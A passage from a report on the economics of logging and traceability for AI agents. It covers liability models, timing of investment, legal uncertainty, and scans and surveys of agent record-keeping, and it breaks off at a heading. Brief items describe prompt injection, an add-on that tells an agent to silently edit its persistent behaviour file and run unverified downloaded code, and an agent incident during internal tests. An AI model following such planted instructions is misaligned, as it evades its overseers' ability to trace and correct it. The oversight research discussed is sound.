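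*Traceability, Moral Hazard, and Food Safety*, by Starbird, Amanor-Boadu and Roberts, models how often tracing can fail before a supplier stops taking care. If an investigator traces a contaminated batch to its supplier, the supplier pays a direct cost, such as damages or a recall. If nobody can trace it, every supplier in the industry bears an indirect cost, such as lost sales. In the paper's numerical example, a batch sells for 1.00, the direct cost is 10 and the indirect cost is 2. Taking care raises the production cost from 0.85 to 0.90 and cuts contamination from 2% to 0.5%. With these values, the supplier takes care only if tracing fails less than about 54% of the time.

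With other values for these costs, tracing doesn't change whether the supplier takes care. If being identified costs the supplier very little, it will be careless however good the tracing is. If the shared cost is high enough, the supplier will take care even when nobody can identify it. This might be true of an agent developer whose sales would collapse after any scandal in its industry.

A large buyer can make up for some of this by setting its own rules for suppliers. *A Principal-Agent Model for Investigating Traceability Systems Incentives on Food Safety* (Resende-Filho, 2007) models a buyer that decides how reliably to trace ingredients and how much more to pay a supplier when the food proves safe than when it proves unsafe. The supplier's incentive depends on the product of the two. For a supplier that is indifferent to risk, a $1,000 difference with 80% reliable tracing is as strong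 an incentive as a $2,000 difference with 40% reliable tracing. If tracing never works, no payment scheme can create an incentive, because the buyer cannot tell whom to reward.

Such contracts can also affect which suppliers a buyer uses. *Contract Selectivity, Food Safety, and Traceability* (Starbird and Amanor-Boadu, 2007) examines how food processors can use traceability terms to screen out producers that cannot meet their safety specifications. A bank that buys agents from several vendors could use similar terms, but a person harmed by the bank's agent has no contract in which to demand them.

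### Monitoring that raises a firm's own liability

Companies that monitor their employees for misconduct face a similar problem. Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) introduced the idea that liability can discourage monitoring, and Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) developed it into a comparison of liability rules. Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some wrongs, but it also raises them by making the authorities more likely to discover the wrongs that still occur. Arlen and Kraakman call these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect.

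In their example, five employees of an unmonitored company each commit a wrong, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each one. With monitoring, only three employees do so, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If each detected wrong costs the company a fine of F, its expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but raises the company's expected fines by half, before counting the cost of the monitoring. A larger fine makes matters worse because it widens the gap.

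Arlen and Kraakman apply this to brokerages that tape their brokers' calls to guard against fraud. The government can obtain the tapes. The government used the trading records of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, to identify possible illegal trading, and later obtained evidence against the firm from its documents and taped calls.

Strict liability can provide too little incentive to monitor even when monitoring lowers a company's expected fines. In a variant of the example, monitoring raises the probability of detection to one in three and cuts the number of wrongs from five to two, so expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F. If each wrong does harm h, a fine of 3h makes a monitored company's expected fine for each wrong equal to the harm. At that fine, monitoring saves the company h, but it saves society 3h by preventing three wrongs. A fine of 9h would give the company the right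 incentive to monitor, but the company would then expect to pay three times the harm for each remaining wrong. It would overspend on other precautions and might give up useful business.

Arlen and Kraakman focused mainly on deliberate misconduct, which the prospect of detection can deter. When an AI agent makes ordinary errors, logs help by shortening incidents instead. The liability enhancement effect applies in both cases, since a log can reveal an ordinary error as easily as a fraud.

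The effect depends on whether the firm's involvement is already obvious. Arlen and Kraakman note that when a company's liability is clear, finding out which employee was responsible does not increase it. If an agent pays the wrong supplier from the firm's bank account, the firm's role is already clear, and a trace mostly helps to fix the problem. If customer data turns up on a stranger's computer, the trace may be the only evidence connecting the leak to the firm. Fear of liability should therefore discourage logging most for harms whose source is hard to see, which are also the harms that outsiders most need logs to explain.

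### The earlier example under strict liability

The firm in the earlier logging example faces a 5% yearly chance of an incident that would do $400,000 of harm to the firm and $1,600,000 to others. Logging costs $30,000 a year and cuts both amounts by 40%. Suppose the firm is now strictly liable for the harm to others, but injured people can prove its involvement 20% of the time without logs and 80% of the time with them.

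Without logs, the firm's expected liability is 5% × 20% × $1,600,000, or $16,000 a year. With logs, it is 5% × 80% × $960,000, or $38,400. Logs reduce the harm to others by 40% but more than double the firm's expected liability.

Now suppose the law presumes the firm's agent caused the harm whenever the firm cannot produce adequate records, and this raises the chance of liability without logs to 90%. Expected liability without logs becomes $72,000.

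| Expected yearly cost to the firm | No logs | Full logs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Logging | $0 | $30,000 |
| Liability without a presumption | $16,000 | $38,400 |
| **Total without a presumption** | **$36,000** | **$80,400** |
| Liability with a presumption | $72,000 | $38,400 |
| **Total with a presumption** | **$92,000** | **$80,400** |

Logging leaves the firm $44,400 a year worse off without the presumption, but saves it $11,600 with the presumption. Society gains a net $10,000 a year in both cases.

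These percentages are invented, but the firm would still refuse to log under quite different ones. Even if logs left the chance of liability at 20%, logging would lose the firm $15,600 a year, because it would bear too little of the harm to recover the cost. The other $28,800 of its original loss comes from being easier to identify. The firm would not log a more dangerous agent either. Without the presumption, logging raises the firm's expected losses and liability combined, so the firm has more reason not to log as incidents become more likely. It would want logs only if they prevented about 93% of the harm, instead of 40%.

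The result with the presumption is more fragile. If logs make liability 80% likely, the chance of liability without them must be at least 75.5% for logging to pay. A presumption that courts applied only half the time would not raise the chance that high. Nor would a strong presumption if many victims never learned that they had been harmed. If half of all incidents never came to light, the chance of liability would halve, to 45% without logs and 40% with them. The firm would then pay $56,000 a year without logs and $61,200 with them, so it would not log.

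A presumption can also lead to too much logging. Suppose the traces often show that someone else was at fault, so the chance of liability with logs is 40% instead of 80%. The firm would then pay up to $60,800 a year for a logging system that prevents only $40,000 of harm. Some of that spending would shift liability to another company rather than prevent harm.

### When a record clears the firm

If a trace shows that a firm's agent caused harm even though the firm took every precaution, it can clear the firm under negligence but is no defence under strict liability. Hobbs describes a version of this in food law. For many regulatory offences, once a prosecutor has proved that the prohibited act occurred, the accused company must show that it took all reasonable care. Records are an obvious way to do so.

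Records can also show that a firm was not involved at all. In 2004 the Canadian company Maple Leaf Foods announced a system for tracing pork by its DNA. Hobbs reports that one purpose was to let the company prove, in a future food scare in Japan, that the affected meat had not come from its supply chain.

The benefit of keeping logs depends on how careful the firm is. Suppose that without logs, a court that has linked an incident to the firm finds the firm careless 30% of the time, whether or not it was. With logs, the court finds a careful firm careless 5% of the time and a careless firm 90% of the time. The other numbers are the same as before, with no presumption.

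| Expected yearly liability under negligence | No logs | Full logs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | $4,800 | $1,920 |
| Careless firm | $4,800 | $34,560 |

Logging reduces the careful firm's liability by $2,880, even though injured people can link four times as many incidents to the firm. It also saves the firm $8,000 in its own losses, but the total of $10,880 is far less than the $30,000 that logging costs. A negligence rule therefore removes the careful firm's legal penalty for keeping records without giving it enough reason to pay for them, while the careless firm has a strong reason to keep none.

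When logging is expensive, even careful firms go without records, so courts and customers can infer little from their absence. If logging were cheap, careful firms would keep records, and courts and customers might be able to conclude that the rest were less careful. The USDA Economic Research Service describes this process in food labelling, where shoppers can infer that an unlabelled product is not low in fat when rival brands advertise that they are.

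Arlen and Kraakman's main alternative to strict liability is a duty to monitor. A firm that fails to meet the duty pays in full, but one that meets it escapes liability, so monitoring cannot increase the firm's liability. In their example, the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay the whole fine, while one that does pays only for the monitoring. This approach requires courts to know how much monitoring is appropriate. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will sometimes set the duty too high or too low, but argue that even a badly set duty will usually produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

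In the logging example, a duty to log would not be enough with ordinary damages. A firm that ignored the duty would still escape liability 80% of the time and would expect to pay a total of $36,000 a year, against $42,000 for a firm that logged and owed no damages. The award against a firm without logs would have to rise from $1,600,000 to more than $2,200,000 to change its decision.

Under a pure duty, a firm that logged properly would also pay nothing for the $48,000 of expected harm its agent still did to others each year, so it might keep using an agent that was worth less than that. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a composite rule, which sets high penalties but reduces them for a firm that meets its monitoring duties. That firm still owes the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, a firm with logs would owe $960,000 ÷ 80%, or $1,200,000, for each incident traced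 to it. Its expected liability would then be $48,000 a year, equal to the expected harm to others. Logging would still be cheaper only if a firm without logs owed more than $7,000,000 per traced incident.

Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh firm-wide penalties might discourage monitoring in professional firms such as accountancies. A presumption partly avoids this problem because it makes payment more likely without changing the size of the award.

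### Firms that cannot pay

Every calculation so far assumes that the firm can pay what it owes, as do Sumner and Pouliot. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines what happens when the firm cannot pay, and when harm never leads to a judgment. A firm that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to be careful because it can lose no more than it owns.

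Suppose the firm in the example is a start-up with $500,000 available for damages. Even with the 90% presumption, its expected liability is only $22,500 a year without logs, compared with $20,000 with them. The presumption therefore gives it almost no reason to log. A firm would need about $1,340,000 available for damages before the presumption made logging worthwhile. The $7,000,000 penalty would affect even fewer firms. Arlen and Kraakman argue similarly that a state cannot rely on rare but enormous fines for individual employees if the employees it catches cannot pay them.

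Another party in the chain may have more money. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) discuss Hay and Spier's earlier model of products whose users harm third parties. If users can pay in full and can see how safe the product is, making them solely liable gives the best result. If they cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Under that rule, the developer of a small deployer's agent would pay whatever the deployer could not, and so would have a reason to demand good logs from its customers or build logging into the product.

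### Making the deployer or the developer liable

In De Chiara and colleagues' own model, an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, asks an AI system whether to take a risky option but cannot see how accurate the system is. The system sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces an answer from false information. The expert can pay to check the answer, but the check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the expert cannot observe that spending. The expert corresponds to a deployer, and De Chiara and colleagues compare making the expert liable with making the developer liable.

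If the expert is liable, it weighs the full harm and checks answers when checking is worthwhile. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system, because it doesn't pay for accidents and can't charge more for accuracy that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert often checks too little because the developer will pay for accidents. An expert with a lot of reputation to lose may instead check more than is worthwhile, or avoid the risky option too often.

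De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the deployer liable can be the better rule only if it leads the deployer to monitor the system. Checking must be effective relative to its cost, and the system's accuracy must be in a middle range. In one of their numerical illustrations, the risky option is worth 4 to the deployer and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20, plus a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these values, a liable deployer checks favourable answers if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, the deployer takes the safe option whatever the system advises, and above it, the deployer follows the advice unchecked. If the developer is liable instead, the deployer in this example never checks.

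An improvement in the technology can backfire, because users may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. However, De Chiara and colleagues find that the developer should be liable once the system is accurate enough, since checking then adds little and further investment matters more.

The model assumes that whoever is liable always pays, but missing records can make that assumption false. If poor records meant that the liable expert expected to pay for only part of the harm, then with the same values it would stop checking once that part fell below about 51%. At the 20% chance of attribution in the logging example, making the deployer liable would lead to no checking, and the developer would still have no reason to improve the system.

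De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the developer pays if the user checked the system's answer and the user pays if it didn't. This encourages users to check and, as long as they do, preserves the developer's incentive to invest. But the user must be able to prove that it checked. Unless its reputation is at stake, it must also be able to prove what it found, because otherwise it could discover a hallucination, act on the answer anyway and make the developer pay. A trace that records each approval and its result could supply that proof, so a deployer would have a direct financial reason to keep one.

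The conditional rule can also produce checks whose only purpose is to shift liability, even for low-risk tasks where the user would follow the advice whatever the check found. This is more likely when checks are bad at catching errors, since a check that finds nothing is enough to make the developer pay. A deployer could then build up a long record of approvals that cost money and caught few mistakes.

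## Timing models: why firms wait for the first incident

A firm that expects to gain from logging its AI agents may still delay doing so. Gordon and Loeb's original model cannot explain the delay because it covers a single period, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes. Models of timing show that waiting can be a firm's best choice even when it knows that incidents happen and that a defence exists. But these models assume that the firm learns something while it waits, and a firm may not learn anything if it keeps no records of what its agents do.

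### The value of waiting

A real option is an opportunity to invest now or later, with no obligation to invest at all. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied the idea to computer security in 2003, and *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restated and extended their example. A company can hire a security consultant for the coming year for $1,000,000, with no refund if it cancels. The consultant will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month, the company will know which, and it can still hire the consultant for the same fee.

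If the company hires at once, it expects to save $1,440,000 over the year, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires only if the savings turn out to be high, which happens half the time. It then gains 11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000 = $1,200,000, so its expected gain is $600,000. The option to wait is therefore worth $160,000. Waiting costs the company an expected $100,000, because half the time it misses a month of high savings. But waiting saves an expected $260,000, because half the time the company avoids a contract that would have lost $520,000.

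The option to wait is valuable because the savings are uncertain and the fee cannot be recovered. If the company could get its money back, it would have no reason to wait. In the example, the chief security officer, who answers for any breach, wants to hire the consultant immediately, but the chief financial officer refuses. The refusal is correct given the company's own figures, so a firm that rejects a request for better logs is not necessarily careless.

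Security spending is especially prone to this kind of delay. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) told a congressional subcommittee that the main benefit of security spending is the losses it prevents, which nobody can observe. The better a firm's security, the fewer losses it has to learn from. Gordon described waiting as one way to deal with part of this problem. He also said that most executives would rather raise profits by increasing revenue than by cutting costs.

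Learning about breaches at other companies can shorten the wait. In the 2015 extension, the company joins a group whose members report their breaches to one another, which lets it predict the consultant's savings with 85% accuracy. Its best plan is then to hire the consultant at once if the predicted savings are high and wait if they are low, which gives an expected gain of $646,000. This plan is better than always waiting if the accuracy is above about 72%. The group in the example admits only firms that share their own information, but in practice, Gordon said, members of such groups tend to share little and hope to learn a lot.

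### Letting attackers find the weak spot

Böhme and Moore (2010) reach a similar result with a model called the iterated weakest link. A defender has an asset worth $1,000,000 and faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the defender decides which defences to buy. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. Each attack costs the defender $25,000 and reveals a weakness that the defender can fix in the next round.

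The table shows the best strategy as the defender's uncertainty about the attacks, σ, increases.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences bought if the defender can buy only once | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Defences bought at the start if it can add more later | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack if it can add more later | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, a defender that can add defences later starts with nine instead of 12. It suffers more attacks than a defender that can buy only once (6.1% of rounds, against 2.4%), but it wastes less money on defences it doesn't need, so its return on security spending is higher (52.8%, against 31.2%). At σ = 4, a defender that can buy only once buys no defences, because it has too little idea of what to protect. Protection is then worthwhile only if the defender can add to it later.

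British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell as they expected, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present. Many banks later issued devices that check PINs for online payments.

Böhme and Moore conclude that uncertainty alone can make it rational to "under-invest", by which they mean spending less than technical experts would like, not less than is best for society. Their model counts only the defender's own costs, and they accept that harm to others may require governments to act.

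The two models differ on the effect of large up-front costs. In the consultant example, an irreversible fee is a reason to wait, but Böhme and Moore find that at moderate uncertainty, such costs lead the defender to buy more protection at the start.

Their model also assumes that an attack shows the defender which weakness to fix. A firm without good records does not get that information. With the thin record in the invoice case, it would know that a payment had gone wrong but not what to fix. A firm that plans to add other safeguards only as problems appear therefore needs its logs first. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by treating early security work on software as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty.

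### When the lesson depends on the log

Suppose a logging system costs $150,000 to set up and lasts until the end of year five. It will save the firm either $8,000 or $80,000 a year, with equal probability, depending on how often the firm's agent fails. The firm will learn which at the end of year one. Its choices, ignoring interest, are as follows.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
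| Invest now | 5 × $44,000 − $150,000 | $70,000 |
| Wait, learn the risk, and invest only if it is high | 50% × (4 × $80,000 − $150,000) | $85,000 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and invest in year two anyway | 4 × $44,000 − $150,000 | $26,000 |

If the firm is sure to learn the risk, waiting leaves it $15,000 better off than investing now. But if it can learn the risk only from records that nobody kept, it knows no more in year two and has lost a year of savings, so waiting leaves it $44,000 worse off.

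The firm might still learn from an incident at another company. Suppose it has one chance to do so, at the end of year one, and if it learns nothing, it invests in year two without knowing the risk. Waiting is then better only if the chance of learning is above about 75%. A chance that high seems unlikely, because companies rarely publish enough detail to explain an agent's failure.

Each firm would also prefer that another firm keep the records. In a model where several identical firms cannot coordinate and all learn the risk if any one of them logs, a firm that logs now expects to gain $70,000. A firm that waits expects $85,000 if another firm logs and $26,000 if none does. If all the firms follow the same strategy, each logs with the probability that makes the others indifferent between logging and waiting. The chance that nobody logs is then about 6% with two firms and 22% with ten. If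 nobody logs, the firms can still buy logging systems in year two, but they cannot recover the missing records from year one.

The firm could learn more cheaply by keeping a basic record for a year, with just enough detail to show how often the agent fails. In the example, this would be worth up to $15,000. Renting the full system would also remove most of the reason to wait. If the firm could rent it for $30,000 a year and cancel at any time, it would expect to gain $114,000 by starting now, compared with at most $100,000 by waiting.

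Even when waiting benefits the firm, other people bear losses in the meantime. Suppose, as in the earlier logging example, that the firm bears one-fifth of the harm and logs reduce everyone's losses in the same proportion. Society would gain $950,000 if the firm invested now, but only $725,000 if it waited and invested only when its own risk proved high. Waiting would therefore gain the firm $15,000 but reduce the total benefit to society by $225,000.

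### Audits as a trigger

An audit can have the same effect as a first incident, because it makes missing records expensive. In the earlier example, full logging costs the firm a net $22,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that an auditor will ask for the records, the firm will log only if the penalty for not having them exceeds $220,000. If the chance is 2%, the penalty must exceed $1,100,000. A start-up that can pay at most $500,000 would log only if the yearly chance of an audit were above 4.4%.

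The penalty could be a lost contract instead of a fine. If a bank drops suppliers that fail its audits, a supplier that earns more than $220,000 from the bank has the same incentive. Logging brings society a net $10,000 a year in the example, so auditing the firm in one year out of ten is worthwhile only if each audit costs less than $100,000.

Whether an audit leads a firm to keep records beforehand depends on how much notice the firm gets and which period the auditor checks. If the auditor gives three months' notice and checks only current records, the firm can go without logs until the notice arrives. If the auditor asks for the previous year's records, starting to log after the notice is too late. The auditor also has to test whether the records can answer a question, such as who approved a particular payment. Otherwise, the firm can pass with cheap logs that are useless in an investigation.

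Firms may not know what a future auditor will ask for, which is another reason to delay. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews comments on agent security that companies and other organisations sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026. Several commenters described logging standards as underdeveloped. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that any standard NIST publishes, even a voluntary one, will probably become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and influence insurers' requirements. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), lists implementation guidance and the promotion of standards among the roles that commenters saw for government.

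### Unclear law as a reason to wait

Privacy and wiretap laws may discourage logging even where they don't forbid it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to NIST Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a 2026 response to the same request, calls this the "Telemetry Paradox". The detailed monitoring that makes agents secure also means a firm handles more regulated personal data, and the firm often can't tell in advance where the legal limits are.

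In one of the Center's two scenarios, a hospital uses an agent to help process insurance claims. The hospital needs logs of tool calls and the agent's reasoning to detect prompt injection and billing anomalies, but those logs can contain health information that US law requires it to keep to a minimum. European restrictions could also apply if any patients are European. In the other scenario, a software company's agent works inside many customers' systems. The company must compare behaviour across sessions to notice an agent gaining access it should not have, but each customer's contract may set different rules for keeping, viewing and deleting the same logs.

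The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives firms reasons both to keep logs and to limit them. Article 32 requires appropriate security measures, while Article 5 limits how much personal data a firm may collect and how long it may keep it. European data protection authorities accept network security as a legitimate reason for processing data, but they expect the firm to weigh it against people's privacy first and document the result. Even then, the firm can't be certain that regulators will accept its logging design if they investigate. A law that requires firms to keep logs for a set period doesn't necessarily remove this uncertainty, since the EU's AI Act makes its own retention rule subject to data protection law.

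In the United States, separate statutes cover intercepting messages in transit and accessing stored ones, and the data an agent sends to a tool does not fit neatly under either. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but it has also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed.

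The Center argues that these risks are lopsided because a firm that logs too much may commit a specific violation that someone can take to court, while the losses from logging too little are spread out and hard to trace to that decision. Small deployers are likely to limit their logging most because they are less able to absorb the legal costs. Firms may also record only what a law plainly requires, such as access to medical files, and leave out the agent's reasoning.

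The larger the penalty for keeping unlawful logs, the less legal doubt it takes to make a firm wait. Suppose logging would certainly save a firm $80,000 a year, and the system again costs $150,000 and lasts five years. At the end of year one, a court will decide whether such logs are lawful, and if they aren't, the firm must scrap the system. Waiting is better only if the chance of an unfavourable ruling is above 53%. If the firm would also owe a $350,000 penalty for the logs it had already kept, waiting is better whenever that chance is above 16%.

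Waiting makes sense in this calculation because the firm expects a court or regulator to clarify the law. If that is unlikely, the firm gains nothing by waiting, and the legal risk is just another drawback of logging. Courts also tend to clarify such questions only after someone sues a firm over the logs it kept, so each firm would prefer that another start logging first.

The Center's evidence that legal doubt delays investment comes from other fields. It cites a finding by Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen that moving from low to high uncertainty roughly halves the first-year response of firms' investment to a change in demand. *Understanding the interaction between cybersecurity and regulation*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, is closer to the subject. It reports that firms often wait when cybersecurity rules are uncertain, and that rising fines bring their spending closer to what the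 rules require. None of this measures how many firms have postponed agent logs for legal reasons. Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling also doesn't support the Center's inference that modest legal ambiguity can eliminate much worthwhile monitoring, because a limit on how much a firm should spend does not show how strongly its spending reacts to legal costs.

The Center tends to favour light regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* quotes the Center's director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, warning AI regulators against rigid rules. In its own comments, the Center asks NIST to define which logs are necessary for security, and prefers technical standards to prescriptive mandates.

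Privacy advocates can reply that some limits on logging are worthwhile, and the Center partly agrees. It accepts that a rule protects people if it stops a firm from collecting data far more revealing than security requires, or from reusing security logs to judge employees' performance. France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for excessive monitoring of its workers, and a court later cut the fine to €15 million but upheld most of the decision. Monitoring tools can also create new leaks. The Center cites research showing that attackers can extract private information through the filters and monitors around an AI model at much higher rates than by attacking the model itself.

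In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance that the stored traces would leak and cause $1,000,000 in harm would cancel society's gain from logging, so a firm that kept no traces would not be underinvesting.

Clearer law would not remove this conflict. The Center considers tool-call metadata and error codes a low privacy risk, but they resemble the sparse record in the invoice case, which lacked the detail needed to explain what went wrong.

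### Telling patience from neglect

A firm without logs may have good reasons to wait, may never have considered logging, or may be too confident that its agent will not fail. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) suggests why such overconfidence could be common. Managers rely on experience and judgement to assess rare events, so they may underestimate how often incidents happen and how long new defences take to start working. A manager who plans to add logging after the first incident may also forget that the firm will have no logs of that incident.

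The three explanations predict different behaviour, although mostly before the firm has an incident of its own.

| | Rational waiting | Neglect | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk before any incident | Exists, and is right on average across firms | None | Exists, but is too low on average |
| A similar agent fails at another firm | Revises its estimate and may invest | No reaction | Assumes it is different |
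| A cheap trial or cancellable rental becomes available | Usually takes it | Ignores it | Sees little need for it |
| Its own agent causes a serious incident | Invests | Invests | Invests |

All three kinds of firm may invest after a serious incident, so a rise in spending after a breach cannot show which explanation is right. A firm that had judged its risk correctly can also have good reason to spend more after a breach. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model*, attacks come in clusters and the firm adjusts its spending as they occur, since one attack can signal that more are coming.

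Researchers would need dated records from inside firms to tell the explanations apart. The records would have to show what managers expected an agent's failures to cost, when someone first proposed logging, why the firm refused, and what it did when a similar agent failed elsewhere. Researchers could then compare the managers' forecasts with later incidents and check whether firms that could rent logging started sooner than firms that had to buy it.

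In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues proposed a national database of security investments and their effectiveness. Even basic spending data were missing at the time. Firms did not report security spending separately in their accounts, and surveys had low response rates and figures that nobody could verify. A database of yearly totals would show that a firm had waited to invest, but researchers would need to see the spending proposals that the firm rejected to learn why.

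## Evidence from AI agents: software scans, surveys and incident reports

Researchers have no collection of rejected logging proposals for AI agents, only less direct evidence from scans of agent software, surveys of what companies publish or say they record, and incident reports. The scans and surveys suggest that many agents leave poor records, but they measure those records badly. The incident reports are more detailed and point to a different problem. In the largest incident so far, the firm had extensive records and several warnings but did not act on them in time.

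### What the scans measured

Nian and colleagues, who proposed the five conditions for a usable audit, used a program called Agent Audit to scan six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit reads source code without running it and looks for patterns that suggest security flaws, such as a password written into the code. It produced 617 findings, rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept the language model's input without checking it.

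Nian and colleagues found security flaws rather than missing logs. They use the flaws as a proxy for record-keeping gaps, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible for some flaws. For example, if agents don't verify one another's identity, a log may name the wrong agent. The reasoning is weaker for the most common flaw, because a tool can accept a malicious command and still record it accurately. Nian and colleagues list predicting record-keeping gaps directly from code as an unsolved problem.

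The researchers describe the scan as a conservative lower bound, but 617 is not a count of confirmed flaws. They also scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of the program. That scan produced 680 raw findings. Automatic sorting classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The researchers list 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The false-positive rate for the six projects could be quite different.

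Two of the OpenClaw findings concern traceability. One add-on told the agent to edit a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions, so an attacker could change the agent the same way without anyone noticing. Another contained a command to download and run code from an unverified source, so an investigator could not trace the resulting actions through the add-on's provenance.

The scan is also poor evidence about what firms log, because of the projects it covered. These included Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench, a research benchmark. Nian and colleagues examined no commercial deployments, which may have private logging systems. The scan is still fair evidence that popular open-source agent code has weak security.

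None of the 11 earlier tools and frameworks they reviewed met all five conditions, and only two protected records against tampering. AgentSpec and AGrail, which block forbidden actions, keep no durable audit record. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed covers a model's training and release, but not an agent's tool calls, retries or approvals. AgentOps, a survey of 17 monitoring tools, defines detailed categories for an agent's steps but has no mechanism for attribution.

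Nian and colleagues scored what each publication describes, and most of the 11 are research designs rather than commercial products. If commercial products have the same gaps, some firms may lack full records because nobody sells a complete system, rather than because they won't pay for one.

### Recovering a missing record

Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could do without logs. Their method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly change how a model chooses its words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds the registry of keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage.

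In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Competing methods reached at most 4.2%, but an investigator using the better method would still fail to identify the right agent about three times out of four.

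A firm must install the method before its agents run, so it can't help a firm that never planned for an investigation. The method also identifies only which agent wrote a text. In the invoice case, it might show which of several agents wrote the payment instruction, but not whether a manager approved the payment or which account number the database returned. The researchers tested it against accidental damage and redaction, but not against an attacker trying to remove the pattern.

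All of this evidence comes from programs that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and they say that independent replication would strengthen it.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), led by University of Cambridge researcher Leon Staufer, documents the legal terms, capabilities, autonomy, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety of 30 widely used agents. Of its 240 safety-related entries, 135 have no public information. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party test results for 23.

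Developers did not disclose much more about agents with greater autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The index measures what firms publish, and a firm can keep excellent records without publishing anything about them. Publishing also doesn't guarantee good internal practice. OpenAI makes two of the four agents with published evaluations, yet its agents caused a serious incident a few months later during internal tests, which ran without the safeguards used in its products.

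The index strengthens one argument for sharing records. Nearly all 30 agents in it rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so Hadfield and Koh's concern about correlated mistakes applies to most of the market.

### What firms say they log

Many surveys of firms' agent traceability are sponsored by companies with something to sell. In late 2025 LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, surveyed 1,340 people. It reported that 89% had some form of observability, meaning a way to monitor what their agents do, but only 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Earlier that year the security company SailPoint commissioned a survey of 353 IT professionals responsible for security, and 52% said their company could track and audit the data its agents used or accessed.

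The two surveys are hard to compare. LangChain's respondents were mostly people interested in building agents, and "some form of observability" could include a rolling window of recent log lines. SailPoint asked security staff a narrower question about data. The sponsors' interests also differ, because LangChain benefits if tracing looks like normal practice and SailPoint benefits if companies look exposed.

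*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study with no product to promote, draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies. Its main results cover how people build and check agents, not what they store. It found that 68% of the agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on human evaluation. These findings give some support to the view that thin logs can be sensible, because a full trace prevents less harm when a person checks an agent's work every few steps.

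A self-report cannot show which fields a firm records, how long it keeps them or whether anyone reads them. The respondent may never have tried to use the logs. A better survey would ask each firm to choose a payment or file change that its agent made six weeks ago, find out who authorised it, and report how long that took. A firm that believed it had good records might be unable to identify who gave the authorisation.

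### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

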